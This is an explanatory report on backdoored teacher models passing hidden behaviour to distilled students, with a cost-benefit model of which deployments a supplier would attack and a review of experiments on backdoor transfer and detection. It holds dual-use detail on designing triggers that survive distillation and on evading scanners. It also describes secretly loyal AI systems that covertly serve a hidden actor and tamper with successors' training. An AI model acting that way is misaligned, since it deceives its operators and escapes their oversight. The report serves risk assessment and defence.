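# Which deployments a supplier of backdoored teacher models would attack, and how often

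## Backdoors, teacher models and what their supplier controls

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or topic. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the idea to 2017, when Gu and colleagues trained image classifiers to mislabel any picture with a small added patch. In a language model, the hidden behaviour can be almost anything the model can write, such as help with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse, a refusal of a harmless one, insecure code or a slanted answer about a company.

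Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. But the paper reports that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the behaviour too, and that in some models a single token (a word or part of a word) from the original trigger was enough.

Backdoors can pass from one model to another through distillation, the common practice of training a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Its developer collects prompts, gives them to the teacher, and adjusts the student until it responds in much the same way. When the teacher has a backdoor, results in published experiments range from no measurable transfer to a student whose backdoor works on most triggered inputs. A deployment is a student in actual use,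 together with its users, tools, data and safeguards.

### What the student's developer needs from the teacher

Distillation comes in three forms, which differ in how much of the teacher the student's developer can see.

Distillation from text requires the least access to the teacher. The developer only needs to send prompts and save the answers, which any commercial interface allows. The student is then trained to reproduce those answers.

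Distillation from next-token probabilities goes deeper. Before a language model produces a token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student learns to match that whole list. A usual measure of the mismatch at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. It is zero when the two lists agree. The developer must either run the teacher's weights or find a service that returns probabilities along with text; NIST notes that services differ on this.

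Distillation from internal activations trains the student to reproduce the numbers inside the teacher's layers, so the developer needs the teacher's weights. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) calls the three forms of distillation black-box, grey-box and white-box.

The form matters to a supplier because probabilities carry information that text hides. A teacher that answers "no" may have given "yes" a probability of one in a thousand or one in three, and the written answer is the same. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, give some idea of the difference. Their teachers answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and their students saw only number sequences from those teachers. Students that matched probabilities picked up part of the habit from 90,000 sequences, while the student that saw only text had a set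 50 times as large. (The researchers made the two kinds of teacher in different ways, so the ratio is rough.)

In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and training uses the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token. This is still distillation from probabilities, but the teacher must also be able to score text it did not write. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in this setting.

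### Telling a working backdoor from a damaged model

Two rates describe how a backdoor performs. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the hidden behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does the same. Papers and headlines tend to lead with the attack success rate, which can be very misleading on its own.

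Suppose a developer suspects that a student has a backdoor that makes it comply with dangerous requests. She sends it 100 such requests with the trigger, and it complies with 60. She sends the same requests without the trigger, and it complies with 45. The trigger has added only 15 percentage points. Most of the compliance she first saw comes from the student having lost much of its safety training, which makes it misbehave for everybody. Such a student is of little use to the supplier, because other users can get much the same behavior without the trigger, and any routine safety test will reveal the damage. Rates of 60% with the trigger and 2% without it would instead point to a strong backdoor.

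Fu and colleagues call this difference the conditional gap:

conditional gap = attack success rate − false trigger rate

Real students resemble the invented one. De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Qwen teacher into a smaller Qwen model that complied with harmful requests 63.3% of the time with the trigger and 45.3% without it, a gap of 18 points. The teacher's own rates were 98.4% and 4.3%, so the student had inherited some of the backdoor, along with a lot of general damage to its safety behavior. A Mistral student from the same series complied 20.7% of the time with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so it had not inherited the backdoor. The French-speaking students of Dubiński and colleagues had a cleaner backdoor than the Qwen student, with a much lower attack success rate of 23.5% but a false trigger rate of 0.0%.

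Some of the damage occurs without an attacker. In the main experiment of De Muri and colleagues, students of clean teachers also complied with roughly 10% of harmful requests, and with roughly 20% when the training material was mathematics. An evaluator therefore needs to compare a student's false trigger rate with that of a clean teacher's student before blaming the supplier.

Even a wide gap between refusal rates with and without the trigger can overstate a backdoor's precision. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teachers to refuse ordinary requests that contained a short meaningless string, then tried six other strings of the same length. One group of Qwen teachers refused 96% of requests with the real trigger and 2% of unaltered requests, a gap of 94 points, but they also refused 51% of requests with the other six strings. About half of the gap was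 therefore a reaction to any odd string, and a backdoor that broad will be triggered by accident and attract attention.

Wang and Zhao (2025) add another test in *BackWeak*, a paper on image classifiers. A genuine trigger should have almost no effect on a model that nobody has tampered with. They argue that several earlier attacks on distillation used patterns strong enough to mislead clean classifiers too. If so, a high success rate is partly due to the strength of the pattern itself. These checks require few resources, and a success rate reported without them is weak evidence that a student has inherited anything.

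### Who the supplier could be

The supplier is whoever provides the teacher and has put a backdoor in it. In research on distillation, this is usually someone who alters an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) and uploads the result to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Wang and Zhao point out that these platforms often lack the resources to audit how uploaded models behave. The developer of an original model could also plant a backdoor, as could an insider acting without the employer's knowledge or an intruder in the developer's systems.

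An uploader fully controls the model but starts with no users. An insider or intruder benefits from the developer's existing reputation and customers, but has to hide a change in a model that other people continue to train and test. Wang and Zhao assume an uploader's full control over the teacher's training, so their success rates are probably too high for an intruder with brief access.

How the teacher is delivered also affects what the supplier controls. Fu and colleagues consider both teachers that developers download and teachers that they use through a paid interface. A supplier who hosts the teacher can replace it later. An uploader can take down the file but can't change copies people have already downloaded.

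### A backdoor in the weights is not malicious code

A downloaded model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to produce answers. An attacker can tamper with either. An attacker who hides malicious code in a model file is distributing ordinary malware. Loading the file may be enough to run the code, which can then steal data or let an outsider send commands to the machine. Microsoft describes conventional malware scanning as the first line of defence against such code.

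A backdoor in a model is a learned association, not code that runs. It is spread over the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and Wang and Zhao observe that a file can pass a repository's static security scan and still carry one. A student can learn a backdoor by imitating the teacher's answers, but it does not learn malicious code that way, though such code may well harm the machine on which a developer runs the teacher. Counts of malicious files on model hubs therefore do not measure how many teachers are backdoored. NIST uses "model poisoning" both for models whose suppliers have added malicious code and for models with a learned backdoor.

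Strange conditional behaviour in a model does not prove that someone attacked it. Microsoft notes that benign failures in a model's production can look like backdoors, and NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor cannot be told apart from a naturally occurring feature of the data without an assumption about the attack.

### Two decisions, before and after release

A supplier of backdoored teacher models has to wait for victims to choose its model. The victims also choose the student, the distillation method and most of the training material. Wang and Zhao assume that the supplier knows nothing about these choices except that the victim's data will broadly resemble its own. De Muri and colleagues let the supplier guess which public datasets developers are likely to use. Fu and colleagues, and Sumit and colleagues in their main condition, allow a small share of the student's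 training prompts to contain the trigger, for instance because the teacher's publisher also offers data to go with it. Because the studies assume suppliers with different knowledge and influence, their success rates are not interchangeable.

What the supplier does control comes down to two decisions, taken at different times and with different information.

Before releasing a teacher model, the supplier decides which kinds of deployment the backdoor will target. This means choosing a language, a subject, a type of student model and a hidden behaviour. For example, a behaviour that inserts insecure code has no value in a student that answers billing questions. The supplier makes this choice once, for every future student. Targeting narrowly can limit the backdoor's reach, because a backdoor designed for one kind of training material may transfer poorly to students trained on another.

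The supplier decides whether to use the backdoor after releasing the teacher model, and can decide separately for each deployment. By then, some student models have inherited the backdoor, and the supplier may have learned where a few of them are. To exploit one, the supplier must get the trigger into its input. NIST describes two capabilities that would allow this: query access, where the attacker is a user of the system, and resource control, where the attacker alters documents or web pages that the model will read. The supplier cannot attack a deployment that offers neither, even if its backdoor works perfectly.

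If the trigger is a common feature of conversation, like the female names in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary users will supply it without knowing. De Muri and colleagues tested an existing backdoor of this type, in a model that spoke negatively of OpenAI whenever a user mentioned the company. The supplier of such a teacher model does not have to do anything after release, but cannot choose which deployments to attack. The behaviour appears wherever the trigger comes up, including in deployments where it does not benefit the supplier and in those where somebody is likely to notice it.

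### What counts as one attack

One release can thus lead to anywhere from zero to hundreds of exploited deployments. There may be none because nobody adopted the teacher, the students did not inherit the backdoor, or the supplier found no deployment worth exploiting or none it could reach. Since "attack" can refer to the release or to each exploited deployment, a count of attacks means little unless its unit is stated.

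Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supplier releases one backdoored teacher. Developers deploy 200 of the teacher's students, 50 of which have inherited the backdoor. The supplier uses the backdoor against 5 of these 50 and achieves its aim with 4. In total, it sends 1,000 triggered inputs, and 600 of them produce the hidden behaviour.

| Unit | Count | Rate of success |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored releases | 1 | 1 of 1 led to some exploitation |
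| Deployments of its students | 200 | 4 exploited, or 2% |
| Deployments that inherited the backdoor | 50 | 4 exploited, or 8% |
| Deployments the supplier tried to exploit | 5 | 4 exploited, or 80% |
| Triggered inputs | 1,000 | 600 showed the behaviour, or 60% |

Every row is correct. Only the last corresponds to the attack success rate reported in laboratory papers, and it doesn't show how many deployments the supplier left alone. Someone assessing the risk to their deployment needs the attack probability, which is the probability that an attacker tries to exploit a given deployment at least once in a set period, such as a year. A thousand triggered inputs to one student in that year still count as one attacked deployment. If ordinary users set off the backdoor, the supplier's attempt is the release itself, and every deployment that inherited the behaviour and receives the trigger in use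 counts as attacked.

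## How a supplier would weigh cost against payoff

In the invented example of a teacher with 200 students, the supplier tried to exploit only 5 of the 50 deployments that had inherited the backdoor. An attacker who wants money may well pass over a working backdoor, because using it costs something and may bring in very little. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this as a condition that any lasting criminal business has to meet:

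$$E\{G\} - C > 0$$

Here $E\{G\}$ is the average gain from an attack and $C$ is its cost. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, averages the gain over all attempts, including failures, and counts finding suitable victims beforehand and turning access into money afterwards as part of the cost.

Suppose a fraud brings in 10,000 when it works and each attempt costs 600. If it works once in 20 attempts, the average gain is 500 per attempt, so the fraudster loses an average of 100 each time.

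*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, uses this reasoning to explain why most internet users seem to get through a year unharmed despite careless habits. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An attacker with one victim in mind needs only one weak point, while one who tries the same method on a million people pays for every attempt and earns only from those that work.

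Both works are about ordinary internet crime. Applied to backdoored teacher models, the condition describes what a supplier has reason to do, which is weaker than evidence of what suppliers have done.

### One release, many separate exploitations

Herley also divides attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost:

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N)$$

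Phishing emails and computer worms are scalable attacks, meaning that their cost doesn't rise in proportion to the number of victims. The cost of a non-scalable attack does, because the attacker has to do something for each victim, such as research their life or get physically close to their screen. Herley considers most types of attack non-scalable, although the ones people see in their inboxes are scalable.

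A supplier makes and publishes a backdoored teacher once, and each additional student adds almost nothing to that cost. Exploiting the backdoor, however, usually takes separate work for each deployment. The supplier has to learn that the deployment descends from its teacher, get the trigger into the input, and find a use for the output, which could be a password in one deployment and a flaw in unreleased software in another. Herley describes a similar pattern in the "Nigerian" advance-fee fraud, where the fraudster spams a huge number of people and then has to work on each person who replies.

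When ordinary users supply the trigger, as with the model that spoke badly of OpenAI, the supplier doesn't need a separate step to exploit the backdoor, so the whole attack is scalable. But Herley notes that attacks on this scale are hard to hide, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. Each slanted answer is also worth very little, so a supplier who relies on them needs a great many conversations before anyone notices the pattern.

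Herley wrote before language models could look up a victim's employer or keep up a correspondence. Work that a criminal can hand to a model now costs less per victim, so some attacks that Herley calls non-scalable may have become more scalable. The distinction is still useful, but the category an attack belongs to can change.

### The supplier's calculation

A supplier can combine these costs and gains in one sum. Four quantities describe each deployment that might use the teacher:

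- $r$, the probability that its developer adopts the teacher;
- $p$, the ease, or probability that an attack on the deployment succeeds if the supplier tries it;
- $g$, the payoff, or what a successful attack is worth to the supplier;
- $c$, the cost of exploiting that one deployment.

Three more describe the release as a whole. $F$ is the cost of making and spreading the teacher, $q$ is the probability that somebody exposes the backdoor, and $L$ is what the supplier loses if that happens. The expected value of the release is then

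$$V = \sum_i r_i \times \max(0,\; p_i \times g_i - c_i)\; -\; F\; -\; q \times L$$

where $i$ runs over all the deployments. The part inside the brackets is Herley's condition applied to one deployment. The supplier can leave an unprofitable deployment alone, which is why $\max$ replaces a negative result with zero. Adoption sits outside the brackets because a supplier doesn't have to pay for exploiting a deployment that never used its teacher. What makes developers adopt an unknown teacher, and what makes their students inherit its backdoor, are large subjects of their own, so the example below simply assumes values for $r$ and $p$.

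Take three possible deployments, with invented numbers in any currency:

| Deployment | r | p | g | c | p × g − c | Added to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby chatbot | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 | 200 | −140 | 0 |
| Coding agent | 0.05 | 0.25 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 450 |
| Bank's internal model | 0.01 | 0.05 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

The three deployments add 500 in total. If $F$ is 100 and $q \times L$ is 300, the release is worth 100.

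The supplier ignores the hobby chatbot, even though it is the most likely adopter and the easiest target, because even an attack that was certain to succeed would bring in 100 and cost 200. The bank offers by far the largest payoff but adds only a ninth as much expected profit as the coding agent, partly because it is unlikely to adopt the teacher. Even if it did, the average profit from attacking it would be 5,000, compared with 9,000 for the coding agent, because an attempt on the bank costs 20,000 and fails 19 times out of 20.

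The release makes only a small profit. If the ease of attacking the coding agent fell from 25% to 20%, the agent would add 350 instead of 450, and the release would break even. A supplier who foresaw this would have no reason to publish the teacher.

A supplier that has already published the backdoored model can't recover $F$, so it only has to consider whether the next attack's expected gain exceeds its cost. For the coding agent, that is true whenever $p$ exceeds $c/g$, which is 2.5%. Protection strong enough to make new releases pointless may therefore do nothing to discourage a supplier whose backdoor is already in place.

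The terms in this formula are not new. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) criticizes most research on attacks against machine learning for assuming that the adversary always attacks, even when attacking is unprofitable. The paper studies a different attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Its model includes an initial cost, an ongoing cost for each attack and a reward, which match $F$, $c$ and $p \times g$ quite closely. The attacker may decide not to attack but still bears the initial cost, because investigating a target and building a prototype take time and money.

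They also include something that the formula above leaves out, which is a penalty for failure. A failed attack can teach the defender how the attacker works. If each failure costs the supplier an amount $k$, the profit from trying one deployment becomes

$$p \times g - (1 - p) \times k - c$$

Suppose the penalty $k$ is 6,000 for both the coding agent and the bank. The supplier's expected profit from attacking the coding agent falls from 9,000 to 4,500, so the attack is still worthwhile. The expected profit from attacking the bank falls from 5,000 to −700, so the supplier doesn't attack it. The same penalty protects the bank more because attacks on the bank fail more often.

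### What it costs to make and spread a teacher

The backdoor itself is the cheapest part of $F$. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who teaches cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, put one into an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. By her own account, quoted in the French news report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, she first used fine-tuning (a short round of additional training) to change how the model formats names in JavaScript code. She found this very easy, even when she had told the model to keep the original format. She then added the backdoor, and ten training examples were enough to make the model's code consistently vulnerable to remote code execution, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on someone else's machine.

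The demonstration is good evidence that one person can alter a model cheaply. It is weaker evidence about how well the altered behaviour stays hidden, because Digital Trends, which also covered it, reports neither an attack success rate nor a false trigger rate. If the model also wrote vulnerable code without a trigger, its users might notice quickly. The demonstration also covered only the altered model, while a supplier of teachers needs the behaviour to survive in students.

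Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* also found that larger models were significantly more susceptible to harmful training data, in experiments on 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). But in Anthropic's experiments, the same number of poisoned documents produced a backdoor that worked nearly equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

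Anthropic's study followed models through their original training, while the other study examined three threats, including malicious fine-tuning of existing models. Larger models did not need more poisoned examples in either study. But a supplier has to pay for more computing power to train a larger model, so $F$ can still rise with size.

The rest of $F$ may be much larger than $100. Developers want a teacher that is better than the alternatives, so the supplier has to match those alternatives or attract users some other way. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post about tests on a few hundred backdoored models, argues that anyone who poisons a model by cheap fine-tuning is unlikely to produce one that people deploy. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because altering a file is easier than getting professionals to depend on it.

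Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports no public evidence that anybody has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. If $F$ were only $100, one might expect a few known examples by now. Their absence could mean that spreading a poisoned teacher is expensive or that the payoff has been too small. It could also mean that suppliers have succeeded without being caught, since, according to Semgrep, nobody has a reliable way to detect such tampering.

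Spending more on the teacher can raise $r$. Suppose that, in the example, spending another 300 on quality and publicity would double every probability of adoption. The three deployments would then contribute a total of 1,000, $F$ would be 400, and the release would be worth 300 instead of 100. But more people also examine a popular teacher. If that doubled the probability of exposure, $q \times L$ would rise to 600 and the release would be worth nothing.

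### If a backdoor costs $100, why wouldn't everyone be attacked?

The $100 figure is low, but it doesn't mean that suppliers would attack every deployment they could. Herley, writing about cybercrime in general, argues that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic. A program may find dozens of victims in one day with little supervision, but there is no reason to expect dozens more every day after that. Setting up the program and its infrastructure also costs money, and Herley thinks the hardest part usually comes after the attacker has gained access.

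He also notes that the internet had about two billion users when he wrote. Even with two million criminals, which he estimates is about a third of the number of the world's software developers, each criminal would have a thousand users to attack. No criminal could give each of them the patient attention that a textbook attacker gives one victim.

Cheaper poisoning lowers $F$ but not $c$. If $F$ fell from 100 to zero, the release would be worth 200 instead of 100. Attacking the hobby chatbot would still cost 200 and return 60 on average, so the supplier would still ignore it. However, more suppliers would find it worthwhile to release a backdoored teacher. Developers of coding agents would then face more backdoored teachers, and the makers of hobby chatbots might inherit more backdoors that nobody uses.

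The hobby chatbot becomes a target only if $c$ falls below 60. If a supplier automates the whole attack and brings $c$ down to 10, the chatbot adds 15 to the value of the release, and a thousand such chatbots would add 15,000. The objection is therefore right about backdoors that can be exploited automatically from start to finish, including turning access into money.

### What the supplier risks if somebody finds the backdoor

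The probability of exposure depends partly on how a backdoor works. A backdoor that any odd string can trigger, like some that Sumit and colleagues made, is easier to notice than one meant for a single user. Semgrep calls the targeted kind especially hard to assess.

The risk of detection also depends on how the supplier delivers the teacher. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor and doesn't require advance knowledge of what the backdoor does. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can use it on a downloaded teacher but not on one available only through a paid interface. Publishing the weights therefore exposes a supplier to a risk that it would largely avoid by hosting the teacher itself.

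The loss $L$ differs even more between suppliers. In the example, $q \times L = 300$ could mean a 10% chance of losing 3,000. That might fit an uploader who works under a false name and would have to start again with a new account. A company with customers and a reputation would lose much more. If it stood to lose 30,000 at the same probability of exposure, the release would be worth −2,600. However, the company could also expect more adoption than the uploader, which would raise the release's value.

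The formula simplifies by treating $q \times L$ as fixed, when in fact each attack can reveal the backdoor and spoil the others. Suppose both the coding agent and the bank have adopted the teacher. The supplier expects to make 5,000 from attacking the bank and 9,000 from attacking the coding agent, but attacking the bank first has a 60% chance of exposing the backdoor before the supplier can attack the coding agent. It would gain an expected 5,000 and lose an average of 5,400. A supplier may therefore delay attacking one deployment to protect a more valuable attack on another.

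### What makes a deployment worth attacking

The payoff depends first on what the student can do besides write text. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, in a demonstration, backdoored an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Such an agent could steal data or run malicious code, but only within the permissions its operator had given it. In a chatbot without tools, the same backdoor could at most produce text describing those actions. An assessor can therefore learn a good deal about $g$ from a deployment's list of permissions, which is usually much easier to examine than the model's weights.

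The payoff also depends on what data the student model can reach. A bank's internal model may have access to customer records or merger plans, while a hobby chatbot may have only the conversation. An organisation's size can be a misleading guide to the payoff, because a small contractor whose student handles passwords for several large clients could be worth more to a thief than a large company whose student answers questions about opening hours.

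More users raise the payoff if the backdoor can harm or influence each of them separately. They add much less if the supplier wants one secret, because a second user who can see the same file doesn't help. More users also increase the chance that somebody notices odd behaviour.

A deployment can affect far more people than use it directly. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, a researcher backdoored five open-weight models to behave normally until someone asked them to modify the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on a vast number of machines. When asked to do so, the models included the potentially malicious code in 100% of their outputs. Very few people write kernel code, but a flaw that entered a released version could reach everyone who installs it. For the attack to succeed, though, the code would still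 have to get past the people who review changes to the kernel, and the 100% figure covers only what the models wrote.

The supplier also needs a way to get the trigger into the model's input. A bank's internal model may accept messages only from employees, so the supplier would have to plant the trigger in a document or recruit an employee. A difficult route lowers $p$ and raises $c$. It can also lower $g$, because an attacker who gets one chance to set off the backdoor can take less than one who can return every day.

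The attacker also earns more the longer the backdoor goes unnoticed. Suppose the 40,000 from the coding agent consists of 10,000 from passwords stolen on the first day and 500 a day from 60 days of continued access. If the operator discovered the intrusion after 10 days, the payoff would be 15,000. The coding agent would then add about 138 to the value of the release instead of 450, and the release as a whole would lose about 212, even though the backdoor works as well as before. Quick discovery would matter much less to an attacker who wants only the passwords.

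Finally, a criminal has to turn access into money, which Herley thinks is harder than people often assume. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule can receive one or two transfers before further ones start to bounce. Thieves can steal passwords by the thousand, but the supply of mules limits how many they can use. According to Herley, this explains reports that stolen bank credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

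His other figures also show that access can be worth far less to an attacker than the damage a victim imagines or suffers. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Criminals who controlled other people's computers could sell access to them for roughly $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries. These prices are more than a decade old, and ransomware has since given criminals a more direct way to make victims pay, so they are a poor guide to what a compromised coding agent would sell for today.

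An estimate of $g$ should be based on what the supplier would earn from an attack, not on what the incident would cost the victim, because a supplier deciding whether to attack would consider only its own earnings. A bank might spend millions investigating an intrusion that earned the intruder nothing.

### Criminals, states and insiders

Herley limits his condition to attackers who want money. Attackers with other goals may need nothing beyond access. Someone who defaces a website, or publishes a company's files to embarrass it, doesn't need to recruit money mules. A state that wants to read a bank's correspondence can use it without selling it.

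Suppliers with different motives can rank the same deployments differently. Suppose a state values the contents of the bank's internal model at 5,000,000, ten times as much as a criminal does, and everything else in the example stays the same. The bank then adds 2,300 to the value of the release and the coding agent still adds 450, so the state's best target is the bank rather than the coding agent, which was the criminal's. A state might also spend more to raise $p$, for instance by recruiting an employee. An assessor who considers only which deployments would be profitable to rob could therefore miss those most at risk from spies.

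Some attackers may want influence that lasts. A model has a "secret loyalty" if someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues, lists an adversary state and an AI company executive among the actors such a model might serve. It reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that audits based only on the models' answers fail to detect them. It also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can favour one person in practice, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish that anyone planned it.

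Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts these loyalties along two scales. The first is when the loyalty shows, which ranges from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to situations the model judges for itself. The second is what the model then does, which ranges from one action fixed in advance to actions it selects as circumstances require. Most of the backdoors in the experiments this report has described so far are near the narrow end of both scales. A broader loyalty would need less attention from its principal after release, because the model would recognise opportunities to help on its own. This would lower the supplier's $c$ for each deployment.

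It could also mean a higher $g$ as models take on more work. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a LessWrong post that introduces the same paper, argues that covert influence over AI systems becomes more valuable as they gain responsibilities, including developing their own successors. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario from Davidson (2026) in which secretly loyal systems automate AI research and tamper with training so that later models share the loyalty. A supplier who expected this would count a student's descendants as part of the payoff, and might accept a release that yielded nothing in its first years.

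If the payoff is going to grow, though, attacking early may be a mistake. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* argues that Claude 4 Opus, released in 2025, is too limited to meaningfully advance a principal's interests, and that a malicious actor would do better to wait for a model that could stage a coup, persuade people with superhuman skill or pass its loyalty on to future models. Later models are considerably more capable, so this conclusion may not apply to them. The argument also assumes that the attacker will still have the opportunity later. An insider who expects to lose access to the training process next month has a reason to act now, even if attacking today's model would achieve less.

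Unlike other suppliers, an insider at a successful developer doesn't have to build a model or find users for it, so $F$ may be small and $r$ high for many deployments at once. But colleagues may notice the change to the model, and exposure could end the insider's career and lead to prosecution. $q$ may be much lower for an executive who can direct the checks than for a junior engineer who plants the same backdoor.

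The calculation also applies, more loosely, to such attackers, even though they don't seek profit. A spy agency has a limited number of analysts, and an activist has a limited number of evenings, so both have to choose among targets. One can measure $g$ and $c$ in whatever the attacker cares about and keep the rest of the formula.

The formula is less useful for predicting a state's attacks than a criminal's. A criminal's payoff has some connection to prices that an outsider can look up, but a state's interest in a particular bank is usually secret. After any attack, an assessor can claim that the target must have been valuable to someone. The formula therefore can't predict attacks unless the assessor commits to an estimate of $g$ beforehand.

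Herley's condition also rules out few attacks when the gain is practically unlimited. An attacker who believes that one deployment will decide a war will try almost anything against it, so its operator has little choice but to defend against every attack it can. An attacker who only wants to show that a backdoor works may care little which deployment it works on, so the hobby chatbot, with its 60% chance of success, could be their best target of the three.

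## Why some students inherit a backdoor and others do not

In the invented example of three deployments, the ease of an attack ranged from 60% for the hobby chatbot to 5% for the bank's internal model. The range measured between students in published experiments is even wider. Teachers whose backdoors worked almost every time have produced students that showed the hidden behaviour on 0% to 97% of triggered inputs.

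Inheritance is only part of what makes a deployment easy to attack. Researchers type in the trigger themselves, but a supplier has to get it into the deployed student's input and may not be able to. Still, if the student hasn't inherited the backdoor, the supplier has nothing to exploit, however valuable the deployment.

### Older backdoors rarely reach the student

De Muri and colleagues first tested six backdoors built by other researchers. Each made a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The team distilled each of these backdoored teachers into a clean Llama 2 student by matching next-token probabilities on Alpaca, a popular public dataset of general instructions. They then sent the models 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had a language model judge the answers.

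The teachers complied with 10.3% to 93.3% of triggered requests, and their students with 0.7% to 5.7%. In three of the six students, the trigger either had no effect on the compliance rate or lowered it. The largest difference it made in any student was 3 percentage points, or nine answers out of 300.

The researchers think some students didn't inherit the backdoor because its trigger was too rare. To keep a backdoor hidden, its designer usually picks a trigger that hardly anybody would type by accident, but this also tends to keep students from inheriting it. Such triggers were almost absent from Alpaca's instructions, so the students had no chance to learn how their teachers reacted to them.

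A strong backdoor in the teacher therefore does not reliably predict one in the student. The teacher that complied with 93.3% of triggered requests produced a student that complied with 2.0% of them and 1.3% of requests without the trigger. Conversely, researchers have built backdoors that stay dormant in the supplied model and become active only after a developer distils or adapts it, as described in *Taught Well Learned Ill* and in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

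A supplier who reuses a known backdoor can expect very few student models worth exploiting. To reach more, the supplier has to design the backdoor to survive distillation, which adds to the cost of the release and requires some idea of what the students will be like.

### Guessing what the student will train on

In their main experiments, De Muri and colleagues had the supplier guess which public datasets developers would use, and designed the backdoor to suit those datasets. The teacher was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. In one series, the guess covered only Alpaca at first, and the researchers then added ShareGPT (a collection of real conversations with chatbots), a dataset of programming tasks and a dataset of mathematics problems. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests that a student complied with, first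 without the trigger and then with it.

| Student trained on | Clean teacher, no trigger | Supplier anticipated Alpaca | Supplier anticipated Alpaca and ShareGPT | Supplier anticipated Alpaca, ShareGPT and code | Supplier anticipated all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 10.0% | 1.9% / 23.9% | 2.2% / 13.8% | 2.6% / 16.9% | 1.7% / 14.4% |
| ShareGPT | 9.0% | 2.2% / 7.8% | 4.2% / 37.7% | 6.4% / 59.9% | 2.7% / 47.2% |
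| Code | 9.0% | 2.3% / 8.9% | 3.2% / 11.8% | 9.0% / 36.9% | 3.1% / 20.2% |
| Maths | 20.0% | 15.8% / 24.0% | 13.4% / 22.1% | 19.2% / 31.3% | 22.0% / 35.7% |

When the supplier anticipated only Alpaca, the backdoor worked about three times as often in the student trained on Alpaca as in those trained on ShareGPT or code. It still sometimes worked when the supplier guessed wrong, because the datasets are all mostly in English and share much of their vocabulary.

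The ShareGPT student did inherit the backdoor, since the trigger raised its compliance from 2.2% to 7.8% of requests. But the backdoor was almost useless to the supplier, because a clean teacher's student complied with 9.0% of the same requests without any trigger.

The student of the Alpaca-only teacher complied with 1.9% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, while the clean teacher's student complied with 10.0%. A developer who compared the two students with a routine safety test would therefore have picked the one with the backdoor. Its rate was probably lower because the training that hid the backdoor also gave its teacher extra practice in refusing.

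When the supplier anticipated more datasets, the backdoor worked on more of them but often less well on each. The Alpaca student's rate fell from 23.9% with one anticipated dataset to 16.9% with three and 14.4% with four. The code student's rate rose to 36.9% once the supplier anticipated code, then fell to 20.2% when the supplier also anticipated mathematics. But adding code raised the ShareGPT student's rate from 37.7% to 59.9%, perhaps because people often discuss programming in ShareGPT conversations.

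The same trade-off was harsher in a second test, in which the trigger was meant to make the model answer in French. The Alpaca student answered triggered prompts in French 62.8% of the time when the supplier had anticipated only Alpaca, and 12.9% of the time when the supplier had anticipated all four datasets. The mathematics student did so only 0.8% of the time when the supplier had anticipated all four, even though its own dataset was among them.

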